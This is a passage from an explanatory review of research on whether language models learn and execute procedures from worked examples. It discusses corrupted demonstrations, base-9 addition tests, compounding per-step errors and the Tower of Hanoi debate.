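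One printed answer to that variant shows that a model can misread a procedure even when the question is no longer than the examples. The words were "Analy Daniel", so the correct answer is "aa", but the model wrote "aaaiye". It took the first letter of "Analy" and the second of "Daniel", then went back to "Analy" for the third, and kept alternating between the words until it had six letters. The model was following a different rule fairly consistently, not copying the form of the solutions, since one of the demonstrations had two words and stopped after two letters.

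Prior knowledge also matters. Counting and adding digits are among the most familiar procedures in a model's training data, so the demonstrations only have to organise them. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested a much less familiar procedure in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*. The model gets a row of made-up words, takes the last two letters of one word, finds another that begins with those letters, and repeats. At each stop it writes down only the neighbouring word. Without running code, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro never got a whole answer right, even with a description of the task and demonstrations of every step. GPT-4 got 19% right when it could write and run code. The procedure is unfamiliar and also requires a search at each step, so the results do not show which of these caused the failure.

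### What newer models do

Newer models score much higher on Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) tested models on larger and more varied problems, using 360 new tasks based on a recent planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. GPT-5 did about as well as the specialised planning programs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, 11 more than the best of those programs.

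These results overturn the claim that language models can't plan, but they don't show that newer models are better at learning a procedure from worked examples. A model that can solve a problem from its description has little to gain from a demonstration. In some recent work, the example seems to be included mainly to show the output format. The prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) contains the formal rules of Blocksworld, one solved problem with four blocks, and instructions to follow the example's syntax and give only the plan.

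Researchers disguise Blocksworld problems by replacing the familiar names with unrelated ones while keeping the structure the same, which makes prior knowledge less useful. O1-preview's score fell to 52.8% on the disguised problems, though earlier models had solved only a few percent. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did very well on both versions but typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised problem, far more than for an ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on disguised tasks but remained competitive with the best planning programs.

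Thomm and colleagues also gave o1-preview their word-matching task. The model could not work out the procedure from examples alone. When they also described how to do the task in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, it got 70% of the answers right.

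## Does the model follow the steps it is shown or only their form?

A model that writes out its working and gets the right answer may be following the steps in the demonstrations, or it may be copying their layout while solving the problem in a way it already knew. To find out which, researchers alter the steps and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model's answers should change in the way the alteration implies if it follows the steps, but stay about the same if it copies only their form. In classification tasks, researchers give the demonstrations random labels for the same purpose.

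The results seem to conflict. Errors in every step of an addition prompt wiped out accuracy, while invalid reasoning in prompts for several other tasks barely reduced it. But most of these studies measured only how far accuracy fell, so they cannot show whether a model followed the altered steps.

### Planted errors in an addition prompt

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on the detailed addition prompt that had worked well with code-davinci-002. They first checked the model's intermediate steps and found that all of them were correct whenever the final answer was correct. So the model was not writing faulty steps and then giving a correct answer it had found some other way.

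They then planted errors in the demonstrations. Each step contains an equation that adds two digits and the carry, and they changed the second digit. For 128 + 367, the first equation should be 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. The altered prompt has 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, but the total, the carry and the final answer are still right. One version had such errors in a minority of the steps, and another had them in every step.

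Scattered errors in the example steps lowered accuracy slightly, while errors in every step reduced it to nearly 0%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model was following the algorithm in the prompt rather than loosely mimicking its format.

The first result is hard to interpret. A few odd steps would not affect a good learner, which would treat them as mistakes because the others all fit ordinary addition, but they would not affect a model that ignored the numbers either. The collapse is better evidence. If the model had borrowed only the layout and filled it in from its own knowledge of addition, it would have kept getting the sums right, so the content of the steps clearly affected what it wrote.

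### Invalid reasoning that did little harm

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found almost the opposite in *Text and Patterns*. They put wrong steps, such as 5 + 3 = 7 and the claim that two days after 2/2/2022 is 2/6/2022, into the worked examples they gave a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Task | Answer-only demonstrations | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
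|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

On the first three tasks, wrong steps worked about as well as correct ones. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the steps mainly show the model what to include in its output rather than how to solve the problem. The wording of the steps sometimes mattered more than their correctness. When the researchers kept the date calculations correct but wrote the sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("04/19/1969, today is"), accuracy fell to 30.8%, compared with 44.8% when the calculations were wrong.

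The exception was the sports task, in which the model had to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The correct steps state that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball, while the wrong steps assign the activity to another sport. With the wrong steps, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing, and the researchers raise the possibility that the model was actively producing wrong answers. But a model that had learned to consistently say "yes" when the two sports differ and "no" when they match would have scored close to zero, so 46% looks more like confusion.

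In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's Codex on harder problems, the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They rewrote the reasoning in three demonstrations per task so that it was invalid but still reached the correct answer. On average, Codex did best with valid reasoning, nearly as well with invalid reasoning, and worst with answer-only demonstrations, though the order varied between tasks. They also found that the published prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes, including the line (−61) × (−3) = 123.

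One of their invalid demonstrations shows why we can't always tell from accuracy what the model did. The problem is to evaluate "not ((not not True))", which is False. The invalid reasoning is that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" becomes "not True". Applying the same rule again leaves a single "not" and the answer False. Each step reverses the value of the expression, so the two mistakes cancel out. A model that adopted this rule would get every expression with an odd number of "nots" right, but would wrongly answer False for "not not True". We could detect the rule by comparing the model's answers on odd and even cases, but not from its average score.

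There is some direct evidence that models don't adopt faulty reasoning from the examples in a prompt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that after demonstrations with invalid reasoning, models wrote steps for new questions that looked just like those they wrote after valid demonstrations. The models had evidently replaced the faulty reasoning with their own. Performance was clearly lower when the text of the demonstrations was incoherent or irrelevant to the question.

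### When the model doesn't need the steps

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with incorrect chains of thought in the prompt. On coin flips, the model scored 96.8% with incorrect chains and 98.9% with correct ones. On joining the last letters of words, it scored 48.2% with incorrect chains and 51.1% with correct ones.

These results are weak evidence about whether GPT-4 Turbo can follow steps, because it did about as well on both tasks when asked to think step by step without any examples. Correct chains had barely improved its performance, so replacing them with incorrect ones could not lower it much.

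Even the demonstrations meant to be correct may have contained errors. In at least two of the three coin-flip examples that Stechly and colleagues label as an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the reasoning ends with "So the answer is no" but the answer line is "yes". This may be a misprint, but if the model did receive these examples, the contradiction almost never affected its answers.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, proposes a rule that would exclude cases like this. Before interpreting the effect of altered steps, researchers should show that the steps improve accuracy in the first place. Garcia writes the rule for a chain of reasoning supplied with the question itself, but it applies equally well to demonstrations. If A_correct is accuracy with correct steps and A₀ is accuracy with none, then the loss from altered steps

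A_correct − A_altered

means something only when A_correct − A₀ is clearly above zero. For coin flips that gain is about 3 points. For Zhou and colleagues' longest sums it is about 81 points, using answer-only demonstrations as the comparison.

This probably explains much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. On word problems, demonstrations with correct steps improved PaLM's accuracy by 17 points over answer-only demonstrations, and demonstrations with wrong steps improved it by 14. But answer-only demonstrations discourage a model from showing its working, so most of that gain could have come simply from the model writing out steps. A fairer comparison would give the model no demonstrations but ask it to show its working.

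### A fall in accuracy is weak evidence

Even where steps clearly help, a fall in accuracy after the steps are altered does not show that the model followed the altered steps, because a model that cannot make sense of the demonstrations will also get the answers wrong.

Take the addition prompt with an error in every step, and suppose that the model now has to solve 27 + 15. The demonstrations pair digits such as 8 and 7 with the equation 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. There are at least three reasonable ways to continue this pattern:

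- The model lowers the second digit by one but still writes the true total, as the demonstrations do. It gets 7 + 4 + 0 = 12 and 2 + 0 + 1 = 4 (with the wrong digit but the right total in the second column, the true sum being 2 + 1 + 1), so its answer is 42.
- It lowers the second digit and then adds correctly. It gets 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 and 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so its answer is 31.
- It notices that the total is always one more than the numbers shown, and adds one in each column. It gets 13 and then 5, so its answer is 53.

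The first of these reproduces the demonstrations most exactly and gives the right answer. Accuracy near 0% therefore shows that the model did not do this consistently, but it does not show whether the model did the second or third or was just confused. Zhou and colleagues' result rules out a model that ignores the content of the steps, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was carrying out the procedure those steps describe.

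Examining a model's wrong answers would help show whether it follows the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this for errors planted in a model's own working. In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the researchers change the step to "buys 7 more", which makes the total 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue with 12. Only continuing with 12 shows that the model's answer depends on the altered step.

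### A rule that predicts one particular answer

A stronger test replaces the procedure with a different one that is consistent from start to finish. Base-9 addition works well because it differs from ordinary addition only in that a column carries when its total reaches 9 instead of 10. A demonstration could show 36 + 14, with the column totals written in ordinary numbers. The right column gives 6 + 4 = 10, so its digit is 10 − 9 = 1, and 1 is carried. The left column gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the answer is 51.

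Now the model has to solve 27 + 15. In ordinary addition, 7 + 5 = 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 42. In base 9, one writes 12 − 9 = 3 and carries 1, which gives 43.

| Answer | How the model could have reached it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Ordinary addition | The model ignored the altered steps or took them for mistakes |
| 43 | Base-9 addition | The model followed the altered steps |
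| 33 | Base-9 addition without the carry | The model used the new rule but made a slip |
| 46 | Ordinary addition, followed by converting 42 to base 9 | The model recognised base 9 but read 27 and 15 as ordinary numbers |
| Something else | No obvious rule | The altered steps confused the model |

A single answer of 43 could also come from ordinary addition with a small mistake, so the test needs many questions. Longer sums help because the answers under the two rules can then differ in more than one digit. For 357 + 468, ordinary addition gives 825 and base-9 addition gives 836. Each sum also needs at least one column that adds up to 9 or more, because otherwise both rules give the same answer, as they do for 27 + 11, which is 38 either way.

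Suppose that changing the steps in the prompt to those for base-9 addition reduces two models' accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 2%. If one model now gives the base-9 answer 85% of the time, it is following the steps. If the other gives that answer only 3% of the time, it usually produces neither the ordinary sum nor the one the steps lead to.

A model that answers 42 may have taken the unusual sums for mistakes, as it may with wrong labels, so the answer does not prove mimicry. Adding a sentence such as "the examples are correct and use an unusual rule" to the prompt would make this misreading less likely without revealing the rule.

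An answer of 43 shows that the steps controlled the model's output, but not that the model learned the procedure from them, because its training data will have included other number bases. Showing that it learned the procedure from the prompt would require a rule that could not have been in its training data.

### Addition in other bases

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models from that year on familiar tasks with one rule changed. The 11 tasks included two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and programming in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The prompt stated the new rule and usually gave no demonstrations, so the main experiment tested whether models could apply a stated rule, not whether they could infer one from examples.

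The models generally did better than guessing under the changed rules, but much worse than under the usual ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that a model had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked an easier question that depends on the same rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instruction does not explain most of its errors.

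Wu and colleagues then added up to 16 worked demonstrations to the addition prompts. GPT-4's accuracy in other bases moved closer to its accuracy in base 10, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. The improvement levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 16. In bases 11 and 16, which use letters as extra digits, GPT-4 was less accurate with one demonstration than with none.

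This is evidence for something between following steps and reciting. GPT-4's accuracy fell more than it should have if the model had a general procedure for column addition, since only the number at which a column carries had changed. But demonstrations helped, which they should not have if it could only recite. The models were also better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in text, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than similarity to ordinary addition. Wu and colleagues also think reasoning and reciting can coexist.

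Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the changed tasks may be harder in themselves. Base-9 sums have more digits on average, and base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. People might also do worse in base 9 if they had to answer quickly. The researchers expect people could handle base 9 with enough time, but they did not test this.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) raises a different objection to tests that change the number base, such as 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Changing the base only replaces one known setting with another, so the model doesn't have to work out anything hidden. That is a problem for a study of counterfactual reasoning, but it helps here because the altered rule should be as simple as possible. The paper also reports that newer models are good at simple changes of this kind. On school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had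 to apply a change and 68.6% on full counterfactual questions.

### Altered steps in newer models

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023, and later models are much better at arithmetic. Strong models often no longer need demonstrations, which is a problem for the corruption test. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that irrelevant or corrupted demonstrations barely changed the accuracy of recent strong models on maths problems, and that correct ones mainly helped them to use the right output format. As with the coin-flip result, this does not show that these models would be unable to follow an unfamiliar procedure.

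The effect of wrong steps also depends on the number of demonstrations. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from 2024 with 8 to 32 billion weights. With four or five demonstrations, wrong steps made little difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, wrong steps halved accuracy on word problems and questions about dates. The studies by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh and by Schaeffer and colleagues may have found so little harm partly because their prompts were short.

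For the word problems, Yang and colleagues swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in every step but kept the correct answers, so 5 + 4 = 9 would become 5 − 4 = 9. Although the change is systematic, we can't predict a single answer from it, because a model could either subtract or treat the minus sign as a plus. Halved accuracy could mean that the model followed the steps or that it was confused.

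In their coin-flip experiment, they left the steps correct but reversed every "yes" and "no" in the answers. The models, including one with only 8 billion weights, increasingly gave reversed answers. When they kept the answers correct and changed "flipped" to "not flipped" in the steps, accuracy stayed fairly stable. So on this task the models followed the answers in the demonstrations more than the steps.

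Garcia found a similar tendency when the prompt included a finished solution to the question the model had to answer. Errors in the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line stating the final answer, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Models with 3 to 7 billion weights usually repeated a wrong final answer even when all the reasoning before it was correct. A model with 14 billion weights did so 30% of the time, and one with 32 billion about 1% of the time.

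Reasoning models can rely too little or too much on the solutions they are shown. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) found that three such models sometimes ignored a correct solution in the prompt and went on to give a wrong answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes copy steps, and even the conclusion, from a demonstration that only looks similar to the question.

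Copying is hard to identify from a single solution, though. *From Harm to Help* describes a case it counts as inappropriate copying. The demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The new question was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. But if the number uses each of the digits 1 to 8 once, that conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible total is 10. The model may have copied the step without checking any of this, but we can't tell from the step alone.

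The base-9 test could separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the answers. One prompt would show base-9 sums with their working, and another the same sums with only the answers. If a model gave 43 for 27 + 15 after both prompts, the answers alone would have been enough to find the rule. If it gave 43 only after the worked version, the steps must have made the difference.

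## Is the fault in learning the procedure or in carrying it out?

In the base-9 test, a model that answers 33 has used the new rule but failed to carry. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish this execution error from a failure to find the rule. Longer questions give a model more chances to make execution errors, so it may learn a procedure from short examples and still fail on long questions.

Models are less accurate on longer problems even when they are given the whole procedure, so a drop in accuracy with length is weak evidence that a model has failed to learn. But occasional slips in carrying out the procedure don't explain every failure. The best-known case, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, seems to involve more than slips.

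### How small slips add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability

pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 29% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 91% |

The model in the middle row has learned the procedure and is equally reliable at every step, yet its accuracy falls from 95% on short questions to 38% on long ones. A researcher who saw only that drop might conclude that the model had just copied the short examples. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error from about 69 to about 693. A newer model that makes fewer errors per step could therefore look as if it had suddenly learned the algorithm.

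According to Tong and colleagues, this calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, given that all the earlier steps were right, and that the model never recovers from an error. People usually say, less exactly, that it assumes independent steps.

The second part doesn't hold if the model corrects itself. If a model with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance of completing 95 steps correctly rises from 38% to 62%. The first part can fail too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes work by Sinha and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which accuracy per step declined over long tasks and earlier errors led to further ones. Letting the models reason before answering removed the effect of earlier errors.

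Errors in carrying out the procedure can't explain why accuracy on the same questions drops when only the examples get easier, unless easier examples also make those errors more frequent.

### When there is nothing left to infer

The simplest way to rule out a failure to learn is to write the entire procedure into the question. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues did this with 15 open-weight models in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026). Each prompt contained two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps to do in order. For example, with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7, the list might begin with S3 = S1 + S2, which is 15, then S4 = S3 − S2, which is 8. The model had to return the last value.

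Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. No model had to infer a rule, so a failure to infer one cannot explain any of the decline.

Ten of the models usually showed their working, which let the researchers check each step against the model's own earlier values. That way, one wrong number didn't make all the later steps count as wrong. The average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

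That sounds as if the models became much worse at individual steps, but a constant error rate would have nearly the same effect. If accuracy per step is p, the expected share before the first error is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

With p = 0.961, this gives 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95 steps, close to the 28% the researchers measured. The models may therefore have been about as reliable at each step in long procedures as in short ones, although an average over ten models could hide a decline in some of them.

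A single error rate fits the final scores less well. An accuracy of 96.1% per step implies scores of 82% on the shortest procedures and 2% on the longest, but the measured scores were 63% and 20%. This is partly because the average combines very different cases. Two of the 15 models hardly ever gave a right answer at any length, which lowers the average on short procedures. Models also scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and these easier operations keep the average up on long procedures.

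Some failures were missing answers rather than slips. Missing answers made up 29% of the wrong answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for every intermediate step but also for output containing only the final answer. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

Some of the calculations were also harder than "simple arithmetic" suggests, because repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰ and the final answer had to match to three decimal places. When the researchers accepted steps within 1% of the right value instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that Magistral, a French model, completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%. Large numbers were only part of the problem. Even when every value stayed below 100, average accuracy fell from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest.

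### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight.

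The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. You move each smaller stack the same way, until only one disk is left to move. The models still failed at roughly the same number of disks as they had without the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution. This is evidence against a failure to learn, since a model that lacked only the procedure should have improved when the prompt supplied it. However, the algorithm appears in many textbooks and programs, so the models had probably learned it in training and the prompt added little.

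To answer that objection, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces have to swap sides. Again the algorithm didn't help. But the algorithm they supplied was a search method that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the models still had to find the solution themselves.

#### Output limits

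*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the experiment measured how much the models could or would write. At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could produce. But a list for eight disks takes only about 2,500, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The models may instead have cut their answers short. In a replication by someone else, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

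Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that only cut its list short would have made correct moves until it stopped. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether limits on output length caused the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still had trouble at about eight disks, so length limits are an unlikely cause. However, continuing from the middle of a solution may be harder than starting at the beginning, because the model has to work out which part of the algorithm it has reached.

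When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The models weren't following the algorithm, so these failures weren't mistakes in carrying it out.

#### Why constant slips are not enough

Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens. It failed completely at eight disks, where it had solved 18% with the usual randomness. They take this as evidence that the collapse doesn't come from sampling a long series of moves. The result does rule out random sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still make mistakes.

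The position of the errors is better evidence against a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle in nearly every attempt. If it succeeded in 97% of them, its accuracy per move was about 99.9%. At that rate, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 78% of the time and made a mistake within the first 50 moves only 5% of the time. Instead, it nearly always failed, often by about move 50. It also sometimes failed sooner with twelve disks than with ten, although with a constant error rate the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

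So each move became less reliable as the puzzle grew. One possible reason is that the algorithm keeps breaking a stack into smaller stacks, and the model has to track which of these it has finished moving. A list of moves doesn't record this or where the disks are.

A simpler method for solving the Tower of Hanoi would make a better test. Every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same circular direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. Researchers could give the model this rule and have it write down the contents of the pegs after every move. If it then succeeded with ten disks, its main difficulty was probably keeping track of the unfinished tasks.

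#### Impossible crossings and long easy ones

Another puzzle asked models to take pairs of actors and their agents across a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the study had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings.

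Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve it for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That takes at most 197 crossings, because one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others a pair at a time. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is far shorter but harder to find. It could evidently carry out nearly 200 steps when they repeated a simple pattern.

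### The 118 sums

Stechly and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 Turbo often failed their nested arithmetic task because small errors accumulated. Each step in the task adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two single-digit numbers to give a single-digit result, with zero excluded. There are only 118 such steps (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions), and GPT-4 Turbo and four other models answered all of them correctly at several levels of randomness. Stechly and colleagues therefore reject accumulated errors as the explanation and conclude that GPT-4 Turbo had failed to learn the algorithm from the examples.

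But the 118 sums test only the arithmetic in each step. The worked examples also require the model to insert the last result into the expression, copy out the rest and find the innermost bracket. In 1 * (1 * (1 * (1 + (8)))), for instance, it has to replace 1 + (8) with 9 and write 1 * (1 * (1 * (9))) before it can do the next multiplication.

The amount of copying also grows much faster than the number of sums. The model has to copy 14 digits in total for an expression with 5 operations, and 434 for one with 29, the longest in the test. If it did every sum correctly but miscopied one digit in a thousand, it would get through the short expression without a mistake 99% of the time and the long one only 65%. Brackets and signs add more opportunities for error.

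Other studies suggest that keeping track of a long calculation is a separate source of mistakes. In the procedures that Panda and colleagues tested, the most common first error was in the arithmetic. But the share of first errors that came from using the wrong earlier value, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% at 5 steps to 36% at 95. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that inserting blocks of text into a long task harmed the model's running counter far more than its processing of individual items.

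The hint about single-digit results helped, which is also consistent with a fault in carrying out the procedure. The hint doesn't explain how to simplify an expression, but it would help a model notice that something had gone wrong.

None of this proves that GPT-4 Turbo had learned the procedure. The 118 sums rule out one kind of execution error, but deciding between the remaining explanations would require examining the model's written steps. If its first mistake was usually a miscopied digit or a lost bracket, it was probably following the procedure, but if it regularly started with the outermost operation, it had learned the wrong procedure.

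### Controls that separate learning from execution

Four controls help to locate the fault, and each has its own weakness.

Supplying the rule works only if the rule specifies what to do at each step, which the search method for Checker Jumping did not.

One test is to ask the model to state the rule in words, which is easy and requires no long calculation. But a model can give the right answer with the wrong rule, as happened in the grid puzzles, and it may also state the right rule and fail to use it.

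One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask the model for a program and run it. The computer carries out the steps, so a wrong result usually means that the program contains the wrong procedure. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but a short program can produce it, and the same program works for any number of disks. Nearly all the programs worked, although there were too few trials for a firm estimate.

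Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools, because programs that solve these problems are probably in the training data and a model can use one without understanding the problem. They compare this to a student wanting to use software to do the integrals in an exam. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning. But if a model can write the right program and still can't produce the moves, ignorance of the procedure doesn't explain its failure.

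A test of learning from examples should not name the task in the prompt. A researcher could show a model short edit-distance problems without saying what they are and ask for a program that solves them. A program that counts mismatched letters would show that the model had inferred the wrong rule, while one that fills in the standard grid would show that it had found or recognised the right one.

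Checking each step a model takes shows where the first error occurs and what kind it is. This works only if the model writes down its steps, and GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model that Panda and colleagues tested, did so in only 15.5% of its outputs. A model can also reach the right answer after a wrong step, which happened in 12–20% of cases for seven of the ten models that usually showed their working.

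The controls are most useful together. The table shows how to interpret a model that fails on long questions after short examples.

| With the rule supplied | Program written from the examples | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Wrong | It did not learn the rule from the examples |
| Fails | Correct | It knows the rule but cannot carry it out reliably |
| Fails | Wrong | It has both problems, or cannot follow the written rule |
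| Succeeds | Correct | It knows the rule but does not apply it after examples alone |

### Newer models, with and without tools

Recent models can carry out much longer procedures. Panda and colleagues' results include two sets of additions and mixed sums that start from numbers between 0 and 1. On these procedures, which have up to 95 steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of its answers. A much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, did so in 31%. Both had the same instructions, so the difference can't come from how well they inferred a rule.

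DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57% across all the sums, but some of that shortfall probably comes from the scoring, which allowed each step to be off by 0.1% but required the final answer to match to three decimal places. In the 13 sets for which the researchers had kept its working, the model got every step right 95% of the time but the final answer right 82% of the time.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without tools on three tasks that take more work as the input grows. The model had to decide whether a list contains more ones than zeros, decide whether a route exists between two points in a network, and look for two numbers that, added to the last number in a list, give a multiple of a fixed number. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at every input size up to 101, and it used more reasoning tokens on larger inputs. With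 reasoning off, it soon did no better than guessing as the inputs grew.

The researchers also switched off the internal reasoning and told the model to work through each problem in its visible answer. This restored high accuracy on the network and number-matching tasks. But on the list task, the model often refused to count the ones individually or went straight to a wrong total, although it could almost certainly count and had been told to. It failed because it never started the procedure, not because it hadn't learned the procedure or made a mistake while carrying it out.

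Tools still made a large difference to the GPT-5 models from 2025. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of algorithmic problem. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. Output limits are unlikely to explain these declines, because the problems were sized so that their solutions would fit within each model's limit. But the declines don't measure execution errors alone, because the tools included programs that search for solutions as well as the ability to run code.

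Srivastava and colleagues also looked at where models first went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Ordinary models typically failed at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. Both would score zero on the puzzle, but the reasoning models had carried out more than two-thirds of the solution.

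## Can models learn a procedure they have not met in training?

Checking a model's program or written steps can show that it has the right procedure, but not where the procedure came from. Sorting, addition and the Tower of Hanoi all appear many times in training data, so a model that solves such problems after a few examples may only have recognised them. Making the examples easier or harder doesn't show whether the model learned the procedure from them, since recognition can also produce a similar gain at every difficulty. Researchers therefore need tasks that a model cannot recognise.

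To test this, researchers can change a familiar rule, as in base-9 addition, disguise the words of a familiar task, generate an artificial language, or write a rulebook for something that doesn't exist. Each method leaves something familiar, because a model needs some prior knowledge to learn from a prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), a network with random weights was given examples and scored zero on all five tasks.

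The results so far suggest that models can learn some new mappings and procedures from a prompt, mostly by combining things they can already do. Very few of the studies varied the difficulty of the examples.

### Familiar problems in strange symbols

De Wynter's main experiment tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5) on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Eight of the tasks have yes/no answers. In the reversal task, for instance, the model is given a string of symbols such as "gfx" and "chtte" and decides whether the second half is the first half backwards.

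A random generator produced the strings. The first of five test sets came from the same distribution as the examples, and the other four differed from that distribution by increasing amounts. The table gives the best average accuracy across models, for any type of prompt and number of examples, and the average length of the strings in the first and last test sets.

| Task | Best average accuracy | Length in first set | Length in last set |
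|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 40 | 179 |
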